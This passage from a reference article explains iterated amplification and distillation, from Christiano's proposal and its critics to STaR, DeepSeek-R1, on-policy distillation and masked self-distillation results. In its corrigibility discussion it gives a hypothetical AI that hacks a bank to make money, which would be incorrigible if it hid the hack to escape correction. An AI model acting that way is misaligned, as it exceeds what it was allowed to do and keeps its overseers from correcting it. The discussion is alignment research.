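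He therefore needed distillation to preserve alignment as well as ability. He also wanted the distilled model to cost about the same to run as any other trained model, since developers would otherwise have a reason to use something less safe.

Training on Go has an outside check that training on open-ended questions lacks. In the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one participant points out that someone wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, which keeps training tied to reality. Another agrees that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general. When a person and a set of assistants agree on a wrong answer to an open-ended question, no final score exposes the mistake, and the wrong answer goes into the next model's training data.

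Christiano and Amodei described OpenAI's first experiments with the method as preliminary. The aim was to train systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly. They expected later versions to use feedback from actual people.

### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether thinking for longer keeps helping. He imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. A second network could learn to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, and then run for longer still. But if the first network stops improving at some point, the loop stops improving there too, because the network gets no outside feedback about which moves win. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected that people with enough time would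 reach good enough answers to the questions they face.

They also disagreed about how far people can divide up intellectual work. Yudkowsky described workers who each exist for one day, start with arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He doubted that any number of them could devise an advanced optimization method that depends on calculus, unless they blindly followed rules they did not understand, in which case their good intentions would not influence the result. Christiano had raised a similar problem, about a textbook on general relativity whose contributors each work for a day and have never studied calculus. On alignment, he replied that bad behaviour comes from particular optimization pressures, which he hoped to avoid both in the weak agents and in the way they work together. He wanted to settle how far work can be divided by running experiments on simple tasks.

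Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that cutting tasks into small pieces loses knowledge. Christiano wanted small pieces because a person who sees only a little at a time is harder to manipulate with a malicious input. But a translator's skill depends on seeing whole sentences, and translators can't introspect on much of that skill, so they can't write it down as instructions for smaller tasks. Dai thought the same was true of corrigibility, roughly the disposition to help users and keep them in control. An overseer who sees only fragments might take requests too literally and misunderstand what the user wants.

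Christiano accepted that the system would lose some abilities. He planned to avoid incorrigible behaviour reliably, find out whether this creates a "basin of attraction" in which a roughly aligned system improves through correction, and make the system competent enough to stay in it. Dai's test case was an AI that, when asked to make money, hacks into a bank without knowing that its user would object. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence, though it would be incorrigible if the AI hid the hack to avoid correction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this picture. It argues that, in the original version of the idea, corrigibility only lets engineers keep improving a system's other properties, and nothing pulls a system towards corrigibility itself.

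Distillation carries risks because each round produces a model that will face harder questions than any in its training data. Christiano conceded that the scheme needs a guarantee about questions nobody can sample yet, and said this might be its riskiest part. The risk could also accumulate, since if each round had an independent 1 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one in 50 rounds would be about 40 percent. Christiano hoped to limit the risk by training on deliberately difficult cases, verifying the model's behaviour and examining its internal workings.

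A critic asked how the loop could match a system that finds creative solutions by searching a space too large to explore. Christiano answered that AlphaZero has the same problem and handles it by repeating the loop, since each newly trained network in effect makes the next search deeper.

The critic doubted that lessons from short problems always carry over to longer ones. Suppose the task is to find a string of bits that passes a test, and the model has learned a rule that usually gives the first bit. A person who splits a longer search into strings starting with 0 and strings starting with 1 has already fixed that bit, so the rule saves no time on either half. Another participant suggested training the model to estimate how likely each half is to contain a solution and searching the more likely half first. This would shorten the average search but not the worst case. How much each round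 adds therefore depends on how much more can be worked out with further reasoning and how much of that the fast model can learn.

### A numerical model of the lag

A simple model, which is this reference's own illustration and not part of Christiano's proposal, separates these two quantities. Let d be the direct-answer level, g the gain from reasoning and r the reasoning level, all on one scale of difficulty. Each distillation recovers a share c of the gain:

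r_n = d_n + g_n

d_(n+1) = d_n + c · g_n

The lag r − d is g. The share c is the same fraction as in the earlier examples of steps saved. In all three columns below, d starts at 0, g starts at 10 and c is 0.6. In the last column, d can't rise above 12, and a growing reasoning budget adds 5 to the gain each round.

| Round | Constant gain: d / r / lag | Halving gain: d / r / lag | Ceiling at 12: d / r / lag |
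|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 10 / 10 |
| 1 | 6 / 16 / 10 | 6 / 11 / 5 | 6 / 21 / 15 |
| 2 | 12 / 22 / 10 | 9 / 11.5 / 2.5 | 12 / 32 / 20 |
| 3 | 18 / 28 / 10 | 10.5 / 11.75 / 1.25 | 12 / 37 / 25 |
| 4 | 24 / 34 / 10 | 11.25 / 11.88 / 0.63 | 12 / 42 / 30 |

With a constant gain, the fast model passes the first reasoning frontier, 10, in round two, but the current lag stays at 10 however long the loop runs. This assumes that reasoning adds as much to a strong model as to a weak one, and that the fast model can always learn the same share of what reasoning adds.

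The value of c affects only the delay. The fast model takes 1/c rounds, rounded up, to catch up with an earlier frontier, which is two rounds at c = 0.6 and five at c = 0.2. Even with perfect distillation (c = 1), the lag stays at 10, because the fast model matches the previous round's reasoning exactly but its own reasoning adds another 10.

Some lag is useful for Christiano's purposes, because he wanted each new model to have a smarter overseer with some access to how the model works. In this regime, the amplified system that trains the round-one model is at 10 and the new model is at 6 when it answers directly, so the overseer has a margin of 4, or (1 − c)g. That margin applies only to direct answers, because the new model reaches 16 once it can reason for as long as its overseer did.

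With a halving gain, the lag vanishes, although distillation works no better than before. Reasoning simply has less and less to add. Both levels approach 12, which follows from the sum of the gains:

d_∞ = c · g_0 / (1 − q) = 0.6 × 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 12

Here q is the fraction of the gain that survives each round. At q = 0.9 the limit is 60, and the lag takes seven rounds to fall by half. Yudkowsky's Go network, which stops improving with time, fits this case. The lag can also close while progress continues. If the gain in round n were 10/n (10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on), the lag would approach zero while both levels kept rising without limit, ever more slowly.

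In the ceiling regime, the fast model passes the first reasoning frontier in round two and then stops at 12. It never reaches the next frontier, 21, so both the lag and the delay grow without limit. This regime assumes that the model can't do some computations in a direct answer, however it is trained, for instance because the number of layers is fixed. It also assumes that the reasoning budget keeps growing and the extra reasoning keeps improving performance. If the gain stayed at 10, the fast model would stop at 12 and the reasoning frontier at 22, leaving a permanent lag of 10.

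### Measurements that would tell the regimes apart

In all three columns, the first distillation raises d from 0 to 6. An experiment that trains one student and finds that it recovers 60 percent of the gain is therefore compatible with every regime. To tell the regimes apart, researchers could first let the student reason with the original budget and measure how much it gains. They would then need to repeat the loop for several rounds and calculate g and c in each.

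- If g and c both hold steady, the gain is constant.
- If g shrinks while c holds steady, the lag is closing because reasoning has less to add.
- If c falls towards zero while g does not shrink, the fast model is near a ceiling.

In the last column, the measured share falls from 0.6 in the first distillation to 0.4 in the second and 0 in the third. A falling share could also come from too little training data, so a proper test would give the student more examples and, separately, more layers. If only the layers help, the limit is probably the network's depth. Measuring each model at both the old and the new reasoning budget would show how much of any change in g comes from the budget alone.

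The test must also include questions well beyond what the model can solve with reasoning, because a constant gain looks like one that halves each round once r nears the maximum score on a fixed test.

Whether the lag grows also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose reasoning always lets a model solve problems four times as long as it can solve directly, and each distillation doubles the length it can solve directly. Starting from 5 steps, d runs 5, 10, 20 and r runs 20, 40, 80. The lag grows from 15 to 60 when measured in steps, but stays at 2 when measured in doublings, with c = 0.5. On either scale, d reaches each value of r two rounds later.

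On the Elo scale, the KataGo results look closest to constant gain. AlphaGo Zero's large gap is consistent with constant gain, but also with a network that had reached its ceiling with a fixed search budget. Ratings with and without search at successive stages of training could separate the two explanations, because both ratings would keep rising under constant gain but level off at a ceiling.

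## STaR and DeepSeek-R1: training on written reasoning

Expert iteration can also be applied to language models, with a written chain of thought in place of tree search. A model reasons through many questions, a filter keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model trains on what is left. Training a model on its own filtered outputs in this way is a form of self-training. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to give the result of a search in a single pass, but a language model trained this way still writes out its reasoning and learns to do it better.

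### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the best-known early version, the Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. Each worked example includes a rationale, a short written explanation that leads to the answer. One round goes as follows:

1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for every question in the set.
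2. A filter keeps the rationales that ended in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. If this one ends in the correct answer, it joins the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
4. The original pretrained model trains on all the rationales kept so far in the round. The resulting model starts the next round.

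The loop repeats until accuracy stops rising. Going back to the original model each time reduces overfitting.

Without the hint, a question that the model can't solve adds nothing to the training data, so progress stops once the model can't solve any new questions. In an experiment on addition, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent after one round with hints. Without hints, the model generally had to master numbers of one length before it made progress on the next length. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more randomly instead of giving hints, but this produced more answers that were correct despite faulty reasoning and made the trained models worse.

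STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so some bad reasoning gets through. A random guess passes one time in five on a question with five options and half the time on a yes-or-no question. Some of the trained model's rationales merely asserted that the chosen option had the property the question asked for. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out such reasoning.

The STaR paper tested the method on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA consists of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps. The scores are in percent and are now mainly of historical interest.

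| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only, direct answer | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Worked examples only, with rationale | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0 percent on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning to answer directly. STaR let a small model nearly match it by writing a few sentences of reasoning first. But the 60.0 and 72.5 percent in the table come from two different models with the same starting point, so we can't use them to work out how the STaR model would score if it had to answer directly.

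The model showed a small sign of saving steps on GSM8K. It used as many calculation steps as the human solution in 53 to 57 percent of cases, and usually fewer when the counts differed. Sometimes it skipped a step, and occasionally it found a shorter route, such as solving a seven-step problem in one step by ignoring redundant information. These savings were a by-product, since the filter did not reward brevity.

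Several later methods changed parts of the loop. V-STaR also trains a verifier, using the incorrect solutions that STaR throws away. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports gains of 4 to 17 percent for V-STaR on common code and mathematics benchmarks. Quiet-STaR trains a model to generate a short internal rationale alongside each token it predicts, in any text. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups STaR with work by Yuan and colleagues (2023) and Singh and colleagues (2024) as examples of the same bootstrapping idea.

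### Why the steps stay in place

A short formula makes clear what this training improves. Zelikman and colleagues treat the rationale r as a random choice that the model makes between reading question x and giving answer y:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

A model's chance of answering correctly in one attempt is the probability of writing each possible rationale times the probability of answering correctly after it, summed over all rationales. Suppose a model chooses a sound approach 10 percent of the time and a poor one otherwise, and answers correctly after 90 percent of sound approaches and 1 percent of poor ones. Its success rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 10 percent. If training raises the share of sound approaches to 60 percent and changes nothing else, the success rate rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 54 percent. The average number of attempts needed for a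 correct answer falls from about ten to just under two, but the model still writes a full rationale in each attempt.

The training objective has the same structure. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, write the quantity that training on written steps maximizes as

log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r)

Training for direct answers maximizes log p(y | x, ∅) instead, where ∅ is an empty rationale. The objective above lacks that term because the model always sees the answer after the steps that lead to it. Training on written reasoning directly improves how the model chooses and uses those steps. It could also improve direct answers, since they depend on the same weights, but only as a side effect.

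### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied the idea on a much larger scale and replaced STaR's filter with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. For each training question, the model writes 16 responses. A program checks the final answers and the format and gives each response a reward R_i. The training signal for response i is its advantage over the rest of the group:

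A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four responses earn a reward of 1 and twelve earn 0, the four have an advantage of about 1.7 and the twelve about −0.6. Unlike STaR, the method also learns from wrong answers. But it learns nothing when all 16 responses earn the same reward, so a question that the model never solves is as unhelpful as it is for STaR without hints.

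The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This means the average number of attempts needed to solve a problem fell from 6.4 to 1.3. But the model's responses grew steadily longer during training, and fewer attempts do not always mean less computation. If early attempts were 1,000 tokens long and later ones 10,000, the total number of tokens needed for a correct answer would double, from about 6,400 to 12,800.

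DeepSeek-R1 itself came from a longer process that alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples, and it scored 79.8 percent. It solved 61.8 percent of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, using fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved 24.7 percent with 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, although together they used more tokens than one R1 answer. Each of the 16 attempts started again from the question, so it could not build on the others the way later steps in a chain of thought can build on earlier ones.

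DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, but could not get the model to keep improving through repeated rounds of search and training. A language model has far more possible continuations than a game has legal moves, and it was difficult to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning.

### Six smaller models

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. It trained them only to imitate this text, without reinforcement learning. In the table below, AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The "vote" column gives the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts, and the other columns give the accuracy of a single attempt, all in percent.

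| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o's 9.3 percent on AIME. The smaller students still scored much higher with a vote across many attempts than with a single attempt. The difference was 28 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so further training could still greatly reduce the number of attempts needed.

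DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher by applying reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps. This model scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 40.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6 and 57.2 percent. The differences were smaller on MATH-500 (91.6 and 94.3) and GPQA Diamond (55.0 and 62.1). Distillation takes little compute here partly because the teacher had already gone through compute-intensive reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is efficient, but that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

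The students also picked up R1's way of reasoning. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* notes that distillation can encourage a student to reproduce long traces that a problem does not need. *ReJump* (2025) analyses the structure of such traces on MATH-500 and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. Each solution the distilled models tried was less likely to be correct than those their base models tried, but they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, so they reached the right answer more often. Distillation therefore reduces the number of separate responses needed partly by fitting several attempts into one long chain of thought.

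Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found a similar change across 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to label the behaviour in 15,282 responses. Models trained for long reasoning corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55 percent of responses, compared with 3 to 15 percent for ordinary models. When a response to a MATH-500 problem contained at least one detected flaw, the reasoning models reached the right answer 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for the ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models recovered more often (24.5 percent against 11.1 percent). These results are correlations and depend on another model's labels, but they fit the idea that the training mainly teaches a model to find and repair its mistakes in writing.

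### On-policy distillation

Imitating a teacher's text has a weakness. In training, the student always continues from text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own, including mistakes that the teacher would not have made. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the trace. The teacher reads the trace and, at each position, computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common measure of their disagreement at one position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

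D = Σ_i s_i log(s_i / t_i)

Here s_i is the student's probability for token i, and t_i is the teacher's. If the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.51. D is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities agree. Reinforcement learning with a check on the final answer gives one reward for a response of perhaps thousands of tokens. On-policy distillation gives a signal at every token, so it can show where the reasoning went wrong.

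Kevin Lu and the company Thinking Machines Lab published a post about on-policy distillation in 2025, and research on the method grew quickly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists versions for multilingual reasoning, for models that process images and for agents that work over many turns. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose training combines on-policy distillation in several domains with reinforcement learning. Other papers address the problem that the teacher's guidance becomes less useful towards the end of long traces. One likely reason is that after the student makes an early mistake, the teacher has to judge text unlike anything it would have written.

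In its usual form, the method still trains a model to produce a written trace, with better feedback on each token. It may save more attempts than imitation does, but nothing in it trains the model to shorten the trace or to answer before reasoning.

### Success in one sample and in many

If reinforcement learning saves attempts, a natural question is whether it does anything else. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for k attempts is

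pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90 percent and never solves B. Average pass@1 has risen from 6 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

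Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics questions. They tested the model on 821 other problems from the set and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
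| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate in one attempt on Omni-MATH but lowered its success rate in 256 attempts by about five percentage points. A problem with the average success rate would take 3.5 attempts to solve instead of ten. The trained model still solves far fewer problems in one attempt than the base model does in 256, so training captured only part of what the base model could already solve.

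Reinforcement learning improves success in a single attempt more consistently than it reduces success across many attempts. On MATH-500, success in 256 attempts rose slightly before it fell. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three scored slightly higher than the base model on Omni-MATH with 256 attempts (69.2 to 69.7 percent, against 69.1 percent). None of the six clearly increased the number of problems the model could solve.

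With 256 attempts, a model could guess the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems, those with an average accuracy below 5 percent. Of the 25 that the base model answered correctly, 24 had at least one correct chain of thought. They found the same pattern on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. On AIME 2024, given many attempts, the trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that the base model solved.

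They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's reasoning, and found that it was among the responses the base model was already most likely to write. This test used only two AIME problems, so it illustrates the conclusion but does little to establish it. They explain the result by arguing that a language model can explore only what it already has some chance of writing. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from random play in a game with far fewer possible actions, and could keep finding new strategies.

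By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, meaning trained on R1's reasoning traces, solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. A teacher can supply reasoning that the student would almost never have written itself, so distillation can enable the student to solve new problems as well as reduce the attempts it needs on others.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the claim about reinforcement learning. Its full title says that training on a curriculum can carry a model "beyond the base model". Scale may matter too. The run in the table trained a small model for 450 steps, whereas R1-Zero, which is almost a hundred times larger, trained for 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the outcome. *DeepSeek-R1* describes self-checking as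 emerging during reinforcement learning, but it also says that the pretraining data contained many reasoning traces, which let the base model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. That account is close to Yue and colleagues' own.

Both sides can agree that reinforcement learning reduces the number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem. They disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems that the base model would not solve in any realistic number of tries. The answer affects where we place the reasoning frontier. Reinforcement learning clearly moves the frontier outwards if a system must succeed in half of its attempts, but in these experiments the frontier barely moves if the reasoning budget includes 256 attempts and a reliable checker. Many real questions have no such checker, so a correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts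 is of little use because nobody can tell which answer is correct.

### Direct answers after training on traces

Pass@k counts attempts that include written reasoning, so it can't show whether a model needs fewer written steps after training. To measure that, we would need to ask the same model for one-word answers before and after training on traces, using questions outside the training data. The study of the medical model mentioned earlier comes close to this design. After distillation, the model was less committed to its eventual answer before it began writing, but that does not necessarily mean its direct answers became less accurate.

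*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) compares R1 models with and without their reasoning, but only after training. It bypasses the reasoning by inserting text that marks the thinking as finished. On MATH-500, reasoning added about 10 percent to the accuracy of the distilled models and about 5 percent to that of the full R1. The smaller gain for R1 could mean that it needs its reasoning less on these problems, or that its score was already close to the maximum. The comparison probably understates how much written steps contribute, because a model that skips its thinking section can still work through the problem in its answer. A small probing result in *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) also suggests that written reasoning helps. Word-similarity choices read from the activations of two distilled models were less accurate than the larger model's choices after reasoning.

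Pengmei and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained small 12-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities, such as each one's height. One group of models learned to give only the answer to a problem, and the other learned to write the relevant facts first. All the models saw every individual fact, but they saw worked problems about only 90 percent of the entities. The test problems used the other 10 percent.

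The models that wrote out their steps and the models that answered directly both solved every problem about familiar entities. When they had to sort three unfamiliar entities by an attribute, the models that wrote out their steps scored 92 percent and the direct-answer models 18 percent. With four entities, the scores were 83 and 4 percent. When they had to follow two relations in a row, such as finding the city where a person's employer has its headquarters, the scores were 100 and 0 percent. Both groups almost completely failed when they had to find the one entity that met several conditions.

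The direct-answer models had all the facts they needed and answered the training problems perfectly, but could not combine the same kinds of facts for new entities. A test on the training problems alone would have shown no lag. The experiment shows how poorly direct answers can generalize on tasks where a model that writes out its steps does well. It can't show whether training on written reasoning would have improved the direct answers, because these models never had such training.

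## Training a model to skip its own reasoning

A model trained on written reasoning traces still writes out the steps. A more direct way to save steps is to train a model on the conclusions it reaches after reasoning, while withholding some or all of the reasoning. This is a form of internalization, training that removes written steps from a model's output while trying to keep its answers correct. The method is usually self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model, given time to reason. The length of the student's output matters as much as its score, because the student can also improve by writing its reasoning elsewhere in the output.

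### Distilling System 2 into System 1

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the idea at Meta. In psychology, System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. Yu and colleagues use "System 2" for any procedure that makes a language model write intermediate text before its response, including procedures that call the model several times. They compare their method to how a driver plans a new route to work at first and later drives it without thinking.

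The researchers used Llama-2-70B-chat, which is now long out of date. They ran a slow procedure on a set of questions, threw away the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the same model to give the final response straight from the question. They had no answer key, so they filtered out bad training targets by checking whether the model's answers were consistent. For tasks with short answers, they ran the procedure several times on each question, kept the majority answer, and discarded questions that had no majority. For tasks that compare two texts, they swapped the order of the texts and discarded cases where the verdict changed.

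They tried four techniques. In Rephrase and Respond, the model rewrites the question in more detail and then answers it. In System 2 Attention, it first rewrites the prompt to remove irrelevant or biased material. In Branch-Solve-Merge, it judges which of two responses is better by listing criteria, scoring the responses on each one separately, and averaging the scores. The fourth is ordinary chain of thought. Scores below are in percent, and for the judging task they measure agreement with human judges.

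| Technique and task | Direct answer | With the technique | After distillation | Average tokens (in the same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining last letters | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 27 / 42 / 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond, coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 62 / 112 / 50 |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with biased prompts | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 165 / 147 / 56 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, judging responses | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 4 / 2,118 / 4 |
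| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | 57 / 270 / 18 |

Branch-Solve-Merge is the clearest success. The student used four tokens where its teacher used 2,118, and it agreed with people more often. It probably did better because the filter had removed verdicts that depended on the order of the responses. Swapping the order changed 12.2 percent of the student's verdicts, compared with 30.4 percent of the teacher's. The student also did better on MT-bench, a set of questions from outside the training data, where it agreed with people 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent for the teacher.

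The slow procedure explains only part of the rise to 98 percent accuracy on the last-letter task (which turns "Edgar Bob" into "rb"). When Yu and colleagues filtered the model's direct answers in the same way and trained on those, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 69.5 percent. On the coin-flip task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, the same control left accuracy at 54.5 percent, so the improvement there did come from the slow procedure. In both tasks, the student still wrote 25 to 50 tokens, which leaves room for a little reasoning.

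Training a model to skip its chain of thought failed completely on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Yu and colleagues labelled 7,461 training questions by majority vote over ten chains of thought, and 56.81 percent of the labels were correct. The student trained on these labels answered in 18 tokens and scored 7.13 percent, slightly below the original model's 7.58 percent when it answered directly after seeing eight examples. Errors in the labels can't account for this, because a student that had learned to predict the labels for new questions would have scored somewhere near 57 percent.

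The difference between the techniques fits Duan and colleagues' conclusion that a model can weigh evidence in a single pass but can't reproduce multi-step calculation. Branch-Solve-Merge scores its criteria independently, so a network could in principle process them in parallel. In a word problem, each calculation needs the result of the one before, and a fixed number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one pass. Yu and colleagues did not resolve when distillation works, but they pointed to methods that remove the written steps gradually. This approach has done much better on multiplication.

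### How masked self-distillation works

Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, returned to the problem with newer models and a more detailed training signal. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, hybrid models whose two modes share the same weights. In think mode, the model writes a long trace in a marked thinking section before responding. In no-think mode, the prompt already contains an empty thinking section, so the model responds directly.

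The teacher is a frozen copy of the model in think mode, and the student is a copy in no-think mode. Training has four steps:

1. The teacher reasons through the training questions, and Kalwar and colleagues keep only the traces that led to a correct answer.
2. They choose a fraction α of each trace. The teacher reads the question and this opening part of the trace, while the student reads only the question.
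3. The student writes a response.
4. At every token of the response, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's.

Suppose a trace has 2,000 tokens and α is 0.7. The teacher has read the first 1,400 tokens and would go on to write something like the remaining 600, then its response. The student learns to start from the same point without having read or written the first 1,400 tokens. At α = 1, which Kalwar and colleagues call full masking, the teacher has read the entire trace and only has to write the response, so the student learns to write that response immediately. At α = 0, the teacher reads none of the trace, and the student learns to behave in no-think mode as the teacher does in think mode.

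The loss is

Loss(θ) = E_(x,y) [ Σ_t D_KL( π_S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, z_≤k, y_<t) ) ]

- x is the question, and z_≤k is the first k tokens of the teacher's trace z. If the trace has m tokens, k is α·m, rounded down.
- y is a response that the student wrote itself, and y_<t is the part of it before position t.
- π_S(· | x, y_<t) is the list of the student's probabilities for the token at position t, given the question and what it has written so far. The student's weights θ are the only ones that change.
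- π_T(· | x, z_≤k, y_<t) is the teacher's list of probabilities for the same token. The teacher has read the same question and the same unfinished response, plus the masked part of the trace.
- D_KL is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in on-policy distillation.
- Σ_t adds up the divergences over all positions in the response, and E averages the total over questions and responses.

If the student writes a wrong intermediate result, a teacher that has read the right one in the trace usually gives the wrong token a low probability, which raises the loss.

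This version of the divergence is called the reverse KL because it weights disagreements by the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher opens its response in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. A student that always uses the first way has a divergence of log(1/0.495), or 0.70. A student that divides its probability equally between the first and third ways has a divergence of 1.96. The divergence therefore increases only a little when the student drops some of the teacher's ways of responding, but a lot when it produces text that the teacher would hardly ever write. Kalwar and colleagues use this to explain why, at α = 0, the student trained on GSM8K settled on responses of about 1,060 tokens, less than half the teacher's usual length, although nothing in the loss rewards brevity.

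### School mathematics and graph colouring

Kalwar and colleagues trained one set of students on GSM8K and another on graph colouring. A colouring problem has ten points, called vertices, and 18 edges that connect pairs of them. The model must give each vertex one of a few colours so that connected vertices have different colours. The harder graphs have 30 edges and need six colours instead of three or four. They come in two sets, one with edges placed at random and one with a few hubs that have many connections. The table gives the accuracy of the Qwen3-4B models in percent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

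| Test set | Untrained, no-think | Fully masked | 70 percent masked | Unmasked | Teacher, think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1 (258) | 91.4 (302) | 92.9 (1,124) | 93.5 (1,061) | 94.2 (2,332) |
| MATH-500 | 75.2 (1,051) | 74.1 (763) | 75.9 (3,080) | 78.9 (3,340) | 76.9 (5,137) |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 (5,552) | 17.8 (1,609) | 44.4 (13,146) | 46.7 (12,598) | 61.1 (18,190) |
| Graph colouring | 29.2 (1,576) | 11.5 (67) | 97.5 (3,274) | 92.3 (6,369) | 91.9 (6,185) |
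| Harder graphs, random | 13.7 (1,254) | 10.5 (66) | 79.5 (6,906) | 46.7 (12,439) | 45.4 (15,489) |
| Harder graphs, hubs | 18.4 (1,566) | 10.6 (115) | 88.3 (5,185) | 65.7 (10,186) | 62.1 (12,134) |

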